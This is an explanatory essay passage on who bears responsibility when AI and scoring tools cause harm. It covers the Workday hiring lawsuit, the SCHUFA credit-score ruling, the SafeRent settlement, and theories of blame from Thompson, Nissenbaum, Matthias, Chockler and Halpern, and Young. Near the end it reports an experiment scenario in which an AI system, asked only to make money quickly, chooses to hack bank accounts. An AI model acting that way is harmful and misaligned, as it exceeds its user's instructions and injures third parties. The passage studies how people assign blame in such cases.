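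Workday argued that nobody could qualify, because its software does not recommend anyone. But its website advertised "AI- and ML-driven job recommendations". One of its tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in a CV with those in a job advertisement and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin thought that a "low" label could count as a refusal to recommend, even if a recruiter still had to reject the applicant.

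She also described the alleged harm as having to compete on unequal terms, which is an injury whether or not the applicant would have got the job. This makes the recruiter's later choice less important, because an older applicant marked down by a biased tool is harmed as soon as the employer receives the score. Applicants who intend to keep using Workday can therefore ask the court to stop the practice without proving that they would have been hired. To claim lost wages, they may have to prove more about their qualifications and what the employer would have done.

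The order is also the source of an often-repeated figure of 1.1 billion applications. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) describes these as applications that Workday processed, but "rejected" is the correct word. The order quotes Workday as saying that "1.1 billion applications were rejected using Workday" during the period. The figure counts applications, not people, and includes applicants of every age and employers who never switched on the AI, so citing it as the number of people Workday's AI turned down is wrong. Lin called it a rough estimate that ignored the limits on who could join.

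In July 2025 Lin added Spotlight and Fetch to the lawsuit. Both were features from HiredScore, a company Workday had bought the year before. Workday had objected that HiredScore built them on separate technology. Lin postponed ruling on Workday's argument that the features' scoring methods were too different for one lawsuit.

### Chang's case for the agency theory

The politics changed during the case. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal regulator, filed a brief supporting Mobley in April 2024. That June, in *Loper Bright*, the US Supreme Court ended the courts' forty-year practice of deferring to regulators' readings of unclear laws. In January 2025 the EEOC withdrew its guidance on AI hiring tools, and in April an executive order made disparate-impact cases a low priority for federal agencies.

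Lin relied on a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims for age discrimination. Workday has argued that *Loper Bright* undermines that ruling, but Lin replied that the ruling did not depend on deference to the EEOC. In March 2026 Workday asked for permission to appeal on the point. If a higher court agrees with Workday, the age claim could fail even if Workday was every employer's agent.

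Chang argues that the agency theory itself is safe because it rests on the wording of the law, not on a regulator's opinion. Congress did not define "agent", and the Supreme Court held in 1992 that an undefined term with a settled meaning in judge-made law normally keeps that meaning. Under the American Law Institute's summary of agency law, an agent agrees to act on someone else's behalf and subject to that person's control. An employer that signs up for Workday's screening asks Workday to act on its behalf, and Workday agrees by doing the work.

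Control is harder to establish. An employer usually cannot see how a vendor's model ranks people, so it seems odd to say that the employer controls the ranking. Lin's reasoning also contains some tension, since she distinguished *Miller* partly because employers allegedly did not control Workday's tools tightly. Chang answers that a right to control is enough, even if the employer rarely uses it. Employers can cancel the contract, switch features off, audit the results or overrule them, while the software ranks each applicant. Chang calls this arrangement "Functional Control Inversion".

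This is a reasonable reading of agency law, but it does not separate agents from toolmakers, because a customer can also stop using a spreadsheet. To separate them, Chang looks at how much of the decision the software makes in practice. The vendor is an agent if recruiters almost never overrule the software's recommendations, even though they are free to, but not if they treat them as one consideration among several. That test is sensible, but its result could differ between employers using the same product. In the experiments on hiring, online participants mostly followed biased recommendations, while human-resources and banking professionals often ignored them, so a court would need evidence about each employer's recruiters.

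Chang sometimes writes as though this evidence already exists, stating as fact that Workday rejects applicants before anyone at the employer reads their files. The plaintiffs allege this, and Workday disputes it.

### California's rules and the 2026 rulings

California has written a similar idea into its employment regulations. Since October 2025 they have defined an agent as anyone who acts for an employer, directly or indirectly, to exercise "a function traditionally exercised by the employer", expressly including decisions made wholly or partly through an automated system. Chang points out that this definition closely follows Lin's reasoning. The agreement between Lin, the state's regulators and Mobley's lawyers is not the strong evidence for the theory that Chang takes it to be, because the regulators finished their text after Lin's ruling and the lawyers were paid to argue Mobley's case.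 In practice, though, the regulations mean that a vendor covered by California law can no longer claim it had no warning that it might be treated as an agent.

Workday argued that California law did not apply to plaintiffs who lived and had applied for jobs in other states. In May 2026 Lin indicated that she was inclined to disagree, Law360 reported. At a later hearing she called Workday's position "odd" because it seemed to expose the company to the laws of every state and of other countries (Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*). On 22 June she let most of the California claims proceed. The plaintiffs had alleged that Workday designed, trained and ran the screening from its California headquarters. Fellows (2026) explains in *The Workday AI litigation moves forward* that this could bring applicants from elsewhere under California law.

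Workday also argued that it could not be liable under California law if the employer using its software was not. Lin rejected this too, according to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast from the law firm Duane Morris. An agent can be directly liable for its own discrimination, so a plaintiff can establish the vendor's liability without first proving a case against the employer.

She allowed a disability claim by a cancer survivor with asthma, who alleges that the software can infer illness from gaps in employment. She dismissed a new claim about Asian American applicants and struck out allegations about Workday's own hiring because she had not permitted either change. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reported the outcome as a defeat for Workday, which is accurate on the main issues.

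### The fight over evidence

On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to let them represent much larger groups of applicants in claims about race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked her to break up the existing age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday's lawyers described the company as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

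Workday's arguments are now largely about proof. It says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined the case, and that each employer turns on and configures the features. If so, a court would have to decide job by job whether Workday had acted as an agent. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age and declined to give an opinion on causation. If Workday has described the evidence fairly, these are serious problems for the plaintiffs, because disparate impact is a statistical claim and individual accounts of rejection cannot establish it.

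Another of Workday's arguments is weaker. The plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. Workday presents this as a sign that the features made no difference. But most job applications are unsuccessful anyway. *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), from Dayton's BIN 1340, gives the plaintiffs' figures, based on a Workday witness's testimony, of more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 and more than 27 million job offers, or about one offer for every thirteen applications. A tool could noticeably reduce older people's chances and still leave most of them with the same rejections they would have had without it.

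### A credit score that is itself a decision

A similar question arose in EU law from a dispute over a credit score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy, and said that its customers made the lending decisions.

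Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. In case C-634/21, on 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It rejected SCHUFA's defence that a score is only preparation for a decision. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refuse a consumer loan when the applicant's score is poor.

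The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the borrower could demand an explanation from the lender, which did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA knew but would not have had to explain. Lin had a similar concern about her imaginary vendor, although she was filling a gap in liability rather than in access to information.

When a score counts as an automated decision, the agency may produce it only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. The Court left it to the German judges to decide whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring. It did not order SCHUFA to pay for the lost loan. A borrower who wants compensation still has to prove that the agency broke the GDPR and caused them a loss.

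### What the scorer has to explain

The Court of Justice set out what such an explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet suggested that the customer could not afford it. The Court held that the customer was entitled to know, in clear terms, how Dun & Bradstreet had actually used their data to reach that result. It might be enough to show how a different figure, for income or past debts for example, would have changed the score, but not merely to hand over a complicated formula.

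A company that considers part of the answer a trade secret must show that part to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's. National law must not automatically exclude such information from disclosure. The duty to answer goes further than the US duty on lenders to give reasons, because it applies to the company that built the score.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22. The proposal would make the contract justification easier to rely on by allowing an automated decision even where a person could have made it. It would not redefine "decision", so the SCHUFA ruling would still stand if the proposal were adopted as written.

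### The SafeRent settlement

Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts who paid part of her rent with a public housing voucher, was turned down for a flat because of a low score from SafeRent, a tenant-screening company. She offered evidence that she had paid her rent on time for years. The management company replied that it did not accept appeals and could not override the result. If that was true, the landlord had left nearly all of the decision to SafeRent.

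Louis and others sued SafeRent in 2022. They alleged that SafeRent's score relied heavily on credit history and ignored housing vouchers, which guarantee the landlord much of the rent, and that this disproportionately harmed Black and Hispanic applicants. A federal judge in Massachusetts allowed their Fair Housing Act claim to proceed in 2023. SafeRent then settled for about $2.3 million, including legal fees, without admitting wrongdoing, and a court approved the settlement in November 2024. The settlement bars SafeRent for five years from scoring applicants with vouchers unless independent experts have validated the score.

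A settlement sets no precedent, and companies settle weak claims as well as strong ones to avoid the cost of a trial. Louis's case still contrasts usefully with Carmen Arroyo's claim against CoreLogic under the same Act, because SafeRent devised the score, while Arroyo's landlord chose which criminal records mattered.

### Do the rulings conflict?

| Case | Who set the criteria? | How much weight did the output carry? | Who could override it? | Result |
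|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workday | Disputed: applicants blame Workday's AI; Workday says employers configure it | Disputed: applicants say it decided who reached a recruiter | Employers, according to Workday; applicants say some rejections were automatic | Agency claim may proceed; no finding of liability |
| CoreLogic | The landlord, using categories CoreLogic had built | The leasing agent treated "Record(s) Found" as a failed application | The landlord, though it had hidden the full record from leasing staff | CoreLogic won after a trial and an appeal |
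| SCHUFA | SCHUFA | A poor score nearly always led to refusal of a consumer loan | The lender | The score counts as a decision if the lender draws strongly on it |

Much of the difference between these rulings comes from the courts interpreting different laws, so all three can be correct. Mobley can rely on the word "agent" in employment law, and the borrower in the SCHUFA case could rely on a rule about automated decisions. Arroyo had to show that CoreLogic proximately caused the landlord's refusal, and the Second Circuit held that the landlord's own choices made CoreLogic too remote a cause.

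The facts also differ. A product that searches for the records a landlord has asked about is closer to Lin's spreadsheet than a model that makes its own prediction is, although CoreLogic did decide which category each offence belonged in. CoreLogic failed to end its case before trial but won after a full one, and Workday could still win at trial too.

Courts disagree, however, about how to treat a power to override that nobody uses. The Second Circuit gave great weight to what the landlord *could* have done, such as showing its staff the records or investigating further before refusing. The Court of Justice looked instead at what lenders usually did, much as the US government had urged in Arroyo's case.

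The European approach is better for judging how far a supplier took part, because it depends on what happened to applicants. It also protects suppliers whose customers use their own judgment. The Wisconsin bail judges usually made the same choices whether or not they saw the risk assessment, so it would be hard to say that they drew strongly on it. The approach's weakness is that a supplier's duties depend on its customers' habits, which the supplier may not know, though a company that sells scores to hundreds of lenders can at least ask them.

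Heavy reliance on an AI tool cannot be enough on its own to make its supplier a decision-maker. A recruiter might paste fifty CVs into a general-purpose assistant and reject everyone it ranks below tenth without reading further. The recruiter has then left most of the decision to the assistant, but its developer never agreed to screen applicants for that employer. Chang similarly excludes a developer that publishes a model for employers to run themselves, because the employer has not asked the developer to act on its behalf. The assistant's developer would be in a different position if it sold the assistant to employers as a way to screen applicants, because it would then be offering to do the employer's job.

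## When many organisations contribute, is anyone responsible?

The Workday and CoreLogic lawsuits each concern one supplier and its customers, but Hale's arrest involved a developer, a vendor, the state agency that supplied the driving-licence photographs, a detective and a judge. Each can blame another for Hale's nine days in jail and be partly right. This is the problem of many hands, the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for an outcome that many people or organisations contributed to.

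People who raise the problem can mean three things. They may mean that nobody can find out who was responsible, perhaps because the vendor has deleted the search log and no one can tell whether the model or the vendor's settings put Hale at the top. They may mean that nobody was responsible, because every party behaved reasonably and the harm happened anyway. Or they may mean that several parties were responsible but none will have to answer for it, because the detective has immunity, no court will recognise a duty owed by the vendor, and Hale has never heard of the developer. Better records would supply the missing evidence but would not change an immunity rule, and neither better records nor a new immunity rule would put anyone at fault if nobody had done anything wrong.

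### Thompson on officials and their excuses

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this problem in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He observed that so many officials contribute to a modern state's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. He thought the usual responses, blaming whoever was in charge or blaming the whole group, distorted the idea of responsibility. He preferred to judge each official by what they had caused and whether they had acted freely and knowingly.

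In *Designing Responsibility*, a later work on oil spills, bank failures and terrorist attacks, Thompson (2017) examined the excuses that people in large organisations give. One is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." Anyone who says this shifts responsibility to the person who would have stepped in. But that person could say the same about the next person, and if the excuse worked for all of them, nobody would be responsible. This argument adds to Gardner's reply to the vendor that says its customer would otherwise have bought a rival's tool.

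Thompson does not accept ignorance, another common excuse, from executives who should have known that a kind of mistake was likely, even if they did not foresee the particular one. By this standard, people at the face-search company can be responsible even though none of them had heard of Hale, if they should have known that dark pictures often produce wrong names.

Thompson also found that judging people one by one has a limit, because their combined blame may still look small beside the harm. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, gives the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill as a possible example, because the people responsible for the crash may not have been responsible enough, even together, to account for all the damage. At Hale's vendor, one employee might have skipped a test, another approved a careless default setting and a third shortened the training for police customers. These are ordinary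 lapses, but nine days in jail is a serious harm. That mismatch is a reason to hold the company responsible as well as its staff. Thompson accepts that organisations can be fined and condemned, and objects only to doing so without also judging individuals.

### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that computers were making it easier to escape accountability. She identified four barriers to accountability, which were many hands, treating software bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and owning software without accepting liability for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, restates the argument for machine learning.

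Machine learning adds more contributors. One group defines the task and chooses the data, another selects a type of model, others train and compare many versions, and another may monitor the system after release. Many teams also start from a model trained by another company, which had many contributors of its own. A weakness on dark pictures could enter at any of these stages, or start small and grow.

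Cooper and colleagues nevertheless describe tracing such harm as "an addressable technical challenge". *No One to Blame* (2026) is more pessimistic. It lists nine conditions under which it argues accountability for AI cannot be achieved, including the division of work within and between organisations. "Cannot" seems too strong for many of the cases described earlier. Angela Lipps's case involved two police departments and a software company, yet Fargo's police chief could still explain which photograph West Fargo had searched. But that explanation came long after her arrest, too late to help her while she was in jail.

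The excuse about bugs has become more plausible since 1996, because a statistical model will always make some mistakes. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects tumours with 94% accuracy. If it misses a patient's tumour, its developers can say that it is performing as promised, but people decided that this error rate was good enough. Similarly, the vendor in Hale's case chose the score below which its tool returns no name, and so strongly influenced how many wrong names police received.

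Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer for a harm to blaming the bullet for a shooting. Cooper and colleagues add that companies now also blame the person using the system, sometimes when the system's design or advertising encouraged the misuse. Companies cite trade secrecy to keep outside auditors away from their systems while disclaiming liability for what those systems do. This makes it harder to find out who was at fault and to hold them responsible. Cooper and colleagues suggest strict liability for some of these harms, so that victims are not left uncompensated merely because they cannot trace the fault.

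### Does a learning system leave nobody to blame?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias made the bolder claim that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". He reasoned that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it and can predict how it will behave. The maker of a learning system does not write the rules it ends up following, and the operator usually cannot inspect them, so neither has enough control to deserve blame. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they cause.

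This argument is weak where it infers from unpredictable individual outputs that the system's general behaviour is unpredictable too. Nobody at the vendor could have predicted that Hale's name would come up for that still, but they could have tested the tool on thousands of dark pictures and learned how often it returns the wrong person. That is enough to meet Thompson's standard. Someone can also be to blame for choosing to release a system whose behaviour nobody can predict.

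Matthias's argument is more convincing when a developer has tested carefully and the system still fails in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed. Such failures are more likely in a general-purpose assistant, which people use for many kinds of tasks, than in a tool that only compares faces. Even then, the developer no longer has that excuse once it learns of the failure.

Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024) argue in *What's my role?* that when nobody has settled who is responsible for what, the blame can fall on whoever was operating the system. They discuss the view that these gaps can spare individuals from unfair blame, but reject it as a reason to leave responsibilities unclear.

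### The nearest human takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) studied accidents involving complex automated systems and how the media covered them. Her term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator who had little control absorbs the blame, and this protects the technology's reputation.

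One of Ryan and colleagues' worked examples is the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but brought no criminal case against Uber. The driver had been looking away from the road, but federal investigators also criticised Uber's approach to safety. An operator can therefore be at fault and still receive more than a fair share of the blame.

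The leasing agent who turned down Carmen Arroyo's application fits Elish's description well. If the landlord blamed the agent for the refusal, it would be blaming someone its own settings had prevented from opening the record. The detective in Hale's case fits it much less well. The detective lacked the tool's error rates but was free to ring the warehouse, and had the training and authority to do so. Before accepting that a person is in a moral crumple zone, an investigator should establish what that person could have found out and done, because otherwise any careless official could claim to be a victim of the system.

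### What engineers feel answerable for

In *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI practitioners at the other end of the supply chain, including company engineers, academics and contributors to open-source projects. Most acknowledged that AI could do harm, but they usually thought that dealing with it was someone else's job.

Participants' views about who was responsible for preventing harm depended on where they worked. One participant, whose work could go into almost any AI system, compared himself to a manufacturer of pipe-making equipment whose customer made gun barrels. "I don't know how I stop [harm], because I didn't make the gun," he said. An engineer who assembled a translation demonstration from existing parts did not accept full responsibility for those parts, and thought the client who put a service into use had final responsibility.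 A technical lead who built virtual-reality products for defence customers worked much closer to the people using them. He was glad that programme managers dealt with those customers, because it let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

Widder and Nafus attribute much of this to modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts that engineers can work on without knowing the details of the rest. Large systems would be hard to build without it, but it causes problems when engineers treat the people affected by a system as one more part that somebody else maintains. Companies reinforce this habit through the way they assign work. One participant had no time to think about responsible AI because nobody senior had asked him to. Another talked to customers regularly, but his company often gave the ethics assessment to software engineers who did not.

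Engineers can also lose track of the consequences of their work as more clients use it. A participant who worked on a machine-learning framework knew its current clients and was satisfied that none of them was doing harm. He expected to lose that knowledge after a public release, when the framework might have 10,000 clients.

Some of the interviews show that engineers could influence how customers used their work. One company cancelled a contract after press reports about what the customer was doing. In another case, a client asked a computer-vision team for "object tracking" in a garment factory. A team member, who may have been the only person to watch the client's videos, saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night and realised that the system would report them for taking breaks. The team gave the project a low priority until the client went away.

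The interviews covered 27 people, some recruited through the researchers' contacts, so they cannot show how common these attitudes are. They also predate the wide use of general-purpose assistants. But they help explain how a company can honestly report that no employee foresaw a harm. One employee may know how the model fails and another may know how customers use it, but nobody has the job of combining what they know. A court deciding what a developer could have foreseen should therefore consider what the whole company knew or could easily have learned.

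The same thing happens between companies. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* gives three reasons why an institution may not know about a risk in a system it uses: suppliers may keep what they know confidential, they may not realise they have created a risk, or the risk may arise only when several companies' products work together. For example, the developer's model might handle dark pictures adequately until the vendor's software compresses them. The paper would still make the institution primarily responsible, but give the other companies duties based on what they contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented.

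### A number for each party

Two computer scientists have tried to measure how far an outcome depended on each contributor. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from but-for causation and extend it to cases in which several causes would each have been enough. A party's degree of responsibility is

1/(*k* + 1),

where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that party. A party that did not cause the outcome scores 0.

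Their main example is an election with eleven voters. If the winner gets six votes and the loser five, each of the six votes is decisive without any other vote changing, so *k* is 0 and each of those six voters scores 1. If the winner gets all eleven votes, five other people would have to switch sides before any one vote mattered, so *k* is 5 and each voter scores 1/6.

Suppose Hale's arrest needed the match, the detective's request and the judge's signature. If any one of them had been missing, there would have been no arrest, so each scores 1. Now suppose the detective used two tools, both returned Hale's name, and either match would have been enough. The arrest depends on the first tool's match only if the second tool's match is removed. That is one change, so *k* is 1 and each tool scores 1/2. The detective and the judge still score 1.

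| How the arrest came about | First tool | Second tool | Detective | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tool returned Hale's name | 1 | not used | 1 | 1 |
| Two tools did, and either would have been enough | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Two tools did, and the detective needed both to agree | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The detective read the first tool's result and never opened the second | 1 or 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

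The bottom row follows Chockler and Halpern's example of two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it a moment before Billy's would have. Billy scores 0. Suzy scores 1 if the model allows a situation in which she does not throw and Billy's accurate throw still misses, and 1/2 if the model excludes that situation as unreasonable. The first tool's score likewise depends on whether the model allows a situation in which the detective leaves the second result unopened even without the first.

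These scores are not shares of a total. In the case with one tool they add up to 3, which fits the earlier point that the detective's responsibility does not reduce the vendor's. They also count against a common form of the many-hands excuse, because if ten parties were each necessary for an arrest, all ten would score 1. A party's score falls only when other causes could have taken its place.

### From responsibility to blame

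A party can cause a harm that it had no reason to expect, so Chockler and Halpern measure blame separately. They list the situations a party thought possible before it acted, work out its degree of responsibility in each, and take the average, giving more weight to the likelier situations:

degree of blame = sum of (probability of a situation × degree of responsibility in it).

Suppose one of ten marksmen in a firing squad has live ammunition, and nobody knows which one. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. But if each marksman thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the live bullet is theirs, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

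The same calculation works for the face-search vendor. Suppose the vendor believes that when its tool returns a name for a very dark picture, there is an 80% chance that no innocent person will be arrested, because the name is right or the detective will catch the mistake. It also believes there is a 10% chance that its match alone will lead to a wrongful arrest, and a 10% chance that a second tool will return the same wrong name and either match would be enough for the arrest. Its degree of blame is 0.8 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 1/2, or 0.15. Now suppose its test results and customer complaints put those chances at 40%, 40% and 20%. Its degree of blame on that evidence is 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 1/2, or 0.5.

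A vendor that never tested its tool and sincerely believed it to be perfect would score 0 if judged by its own beliefs. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar problem with a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing its well-documented side effects. They point out that a lawyer would argue for judging the doctor by what the doctor should have known. That standard is fairer for vendors too, but the formula cannot determine what a vendor should have known. A court would first have to decide what testing the vendor should have done, which is usually what the parties dispute.

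### What the scores leave out

The shop's camera also scores 1 for Hale's arrest, since there would have been no search without the film. The thief scores 1 too. The measure of responsibility does not distinguish a careless contribution from an innocent one. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refined definition of causation that considers what is normal, which might help to exclude a camera that was working as usual. Explaining why it was wrong to return a name for a very dark picture would still require a separate judgement about duties.

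Chockler and Halpern deliberately left a party's intentions and alternatives out of their measure, and they accept that moral judgement needs both. They suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for it. The measure also doesn't depend on whether a later choice was free. On Chockler and Halpern's definition, the smoker in Hart and Honoré's forest-fire example may be a cause of the fire, as well as the stranger with the petrol.

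Some of the results would be unfair if a court used them to assign fault. If there were five equally bad tools, and any one of them would have been enough to lead to the arrest, each vendor would score 1/5, so a careless company would benefit from having careless competitors. The vendor whose result the detective never opened scores 0, although it may have been as careless as the one whose result led to the arrest. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that US courts do not generally reduce one wrongdoer's responsibility because another also caused the injury.

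They also consider giving some contributions more weight. For example, one person might dump 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch and another 100 pounds, causing the porch to collapse. Weights would not distinguish between the parties to Hale's arrest, because the formula gives a party whose contribution was necessary a score of 1 whatever its weight.

### When can there really be nobody?

In *Voids or Fragmentation*, the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees work out when an outcome can have no responsible person. They set three conditions for responsibility. The person must be able to act intentionally and tell right from wrong. What the person did must have contributed causally, which Braham and van Hees test in much the same way as Porter and colleagues. And the person must have had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute. If nobody meets all three conditions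 for some feature of an outcome, there is a "responsibility void".

Their simplest example is two friends who agree to meet but forget to say where. There are two equally likely places, and the friends pick different ones. Neither is responsible for their failure to meet, because neither had an option that made it less likely. A void can also arise when everyone has a false but justified belief. Suppose the vendor had excellent evidence that police always checked its matches, and the detective had excellent evidence that the vendor's matches were never wrong. Each might reasonably have thought that no innocent person was in danger.

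That is probably the best case for saying that nobody is responsible when an institution acts on an AI output, but it is hard to establish because both beliefs have to be justified, and a general habit of trusting the other party does not justify either. The detective in Hale's case had no evidence that the tool was infallible. A vendor that tells police to verify every match because it knows that some are wrong can hardly be certain that police will always check.

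Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, thought that philosophers had been too quick to conclude that joint action leaves individuals without responsibility. They are more cautious in the later paper, where they concede that their earlier arguments that responsibility voids are unlikely in committees are not very convincing in other settings. An AI supply chain is such a setting, since its members may never meet or even know of one another.

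An ideal decision procedure would never produce a void, and it would make everyone who is responsible for an outcome responsible for the same features of it. In the later paper, Braham and van Hees prove that only a dictatorship can guarantee both. A dictatorship here is a procedure in which one person can bring about any possible outcome regardless of what the others do. Any other procedure will sometimes produce a void or "fragmented" responsibility, in which different people answer for different features of the outcome.

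They illustrate fragmentation with a hiring committee that splits equally between three candidates. Ben and Alice work on social choice theory, and Charlie works on econometrics. The chair breaks the tie for Ben. Members who voted for Alice share responsibility for hiring a social choice theorist but not for hiring a man, while those who voted for Charlie share responsibility for hiring a man but not a social choice theorist.

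Nobody in Hale's case had a dictator's power, since the vendor could not request a warrant and the detective could not sign one. The theorem shows only that a void or fragmentation must be possible under such a procedure, so it does not prove that his arrest involved a void. Fragmentation is a good description of what happened. The vendor answers for returning a name from a picture too dark to compare, the detective for failing to check it, and the judge for signing an application that did not explain how police had identified Hale. Braham and van Hees worry that fragmentation will lead people to argue over whose part was worse, which is a real problem but a smaller one than having nobody answer at all.

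### Giving out duties in advance

Assigning duties beforehand makes it easier to identify who failed to meet them. Ibo van de Poel and colleagues take this approach in *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* (2015), which is largely about engineering. They define the problem as a gap in which a group is responsible for something but none of its members is, and they look for ways to distribute duties among the members to prevent this gap.

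Ryan and colleagues offer a practical method for finding such gaps in safety-critical systems. They draw a diagram of who has to do what, and with which resources, then look for ways each duty could fail, such as being unassigned, duplicated or not communicated. All three faults could have contributed to Hale's arrest. Perhaps neither company had the job of testing the finished product on footage from shop cameras. The detective and the judge both had a duty to scrutinise the identification, and each may have relied on the other. The vendor may have told the detective to verify matches without passing on the error rates that would have shown why this was necessary.

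Thompson would go further and appoint overseers to watch for faults in how an organisation works and recommend changes. If the overseers neglect this job and disaster follows, everyone knows whom to blame, even if many people contributed. Overseers need independence and detailed knowledge, and Thompson admits that these conflict, because people often learn how an organisation really works from friends inside it. Appointing overseers is harder in an AI supply chain. A police chief can appoint someone to oversee detectives, but no one is in charge of the developer, the vendor, the police and the court together, so a regulator or a contract would have to create the role.

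Duties after the harm also need to be assigned. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) separates four responses to harm from AI supply chains. Recourse stops the harm, repair corrects it, reparation compensates for it, and prevention keeps it from happening. For Hale, recourse would be his release, which only the authorities could order. Repair would include clearing his arrest record. The police or the vendor could pay reparation, and preventing the next case might require the developer to retrain its model.

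Hopkins and colleagues argue that the responses people get depend on their market power. A large customer can put pressure on a supplier, and consumers have some collective influence through what they buy. Hale has neither kind of power because he never bought anything from the vendor. The police force can threaten to cancel its contract, so it is in a much better position to demand a repair. That is a good reason to give the force a duty to report wrong matches to the vendor, and the vendor a duty to pass them on to the developer.

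### Young's shared responsibility

Iris Marion Young was most interested in harms that occur even when everyone follows the rules. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she imagined Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat because a developer is converting the building. Sandy struggles to find another flat she can afford within reach of her job, and when she does, she does not have the large deposit the landlord requires. She may become homeless, although nobody she dealt with treated her illegally or even unkindly. Young called this structural injustice, which results from the actions of many people pursuing their own ordinary aims.

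Everyone whose actions help sustain such a structure shares what Young called the "social connection" responsibility for changing it. This responsibility does not imply guilt, and people can fulfil it only by acting together. How much each should do depends on their power to change the structure, how much they benefit from it, how strong their interest in changing it is, and whether they belong to a group that can already act collectively. People the structure harms share the responsibility too, because they have the strongest interest in change.

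Young never meant her theory to replace blame in cases like Hale's arrest, where particular people failed to do particular things. It is more useful for a renter who applies to twenty landlords that all use the same screening score. Each landlord may have a lawful reason to reject applicants with low scores, and the company may have calculated the score correctly, but together they can leave the renter with nowhere to live. By Young's criteria, the scoring company and the largest landlords should do the most to change the practice, because they have the power to change it and profit from it. Renters' groups would also have a part, though a renter might reasonably resent being asked to help fix a system that had shut them out.

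When everyone shares a responsibility, there is a risk that nobody will act on it, and Thompson makes this point about blaming all of society for an organisation's failures. In her foreword to Young's book, Martha Nussbaum objected that if people who ignore a forward-looking responsibility never become guilty of anything, they can go on ignoring it forever. She thought others could blame people once they had failed to do their share. On that view, a scoring company might be blameless when it first learned that its score was shutting renters out across a whole city, but to blame a year later if it had done nothing about it.

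## How are blame and loss divided among several parties at fault?

If the vendor and the detective were both careless, a jury in the United States often decides what percentage of the blame each bears. How much each pays Hale therefore depends partly on how ordinary people divide blame when an AI system is involved. It also depends on the rules for converting those percentages into payments, under which Hale can receive all of his compensation or less than half of it.

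### Blaming a developer, a user and an AI system

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments with people in the UK and the US. Participants read about a user who gave an instruction to a general-purpose AI system, which then hacked hundreds of bank accounts. They rated each party from 0 to 100 on several questions, including how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. The parties' ratings did not have to add up to 100.

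One experiment, with 159 people in the final analysis, included the developer among the parties. Some participants read that a malicious user had ordered the system to hack a bank, and that the developer had released the system even though the developer's own tests showed it could suggest such attacks. Others read that the user had only asked the system to "generate money quickly" and had gone shopping. In that version, the system chose to hack the bank, and the developer had not tested it enough to discover the danger.

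| Party | Blame when the user ordered the hack | Foreseeability when the user ordered the hack | Blame when the user asked only for money | Foreseeability when the user asked only for money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 88 | 71 | 36 | 25 |
| AI system | 49 | 53 | 68 | 61 |
| Developer | 78 | 81 | 82 | 62 |

Participants blamed the developer about equally whether it had ignored a known danger or failed to look for one. This suggests that a developer is unlikely to avoid blame by not testing.

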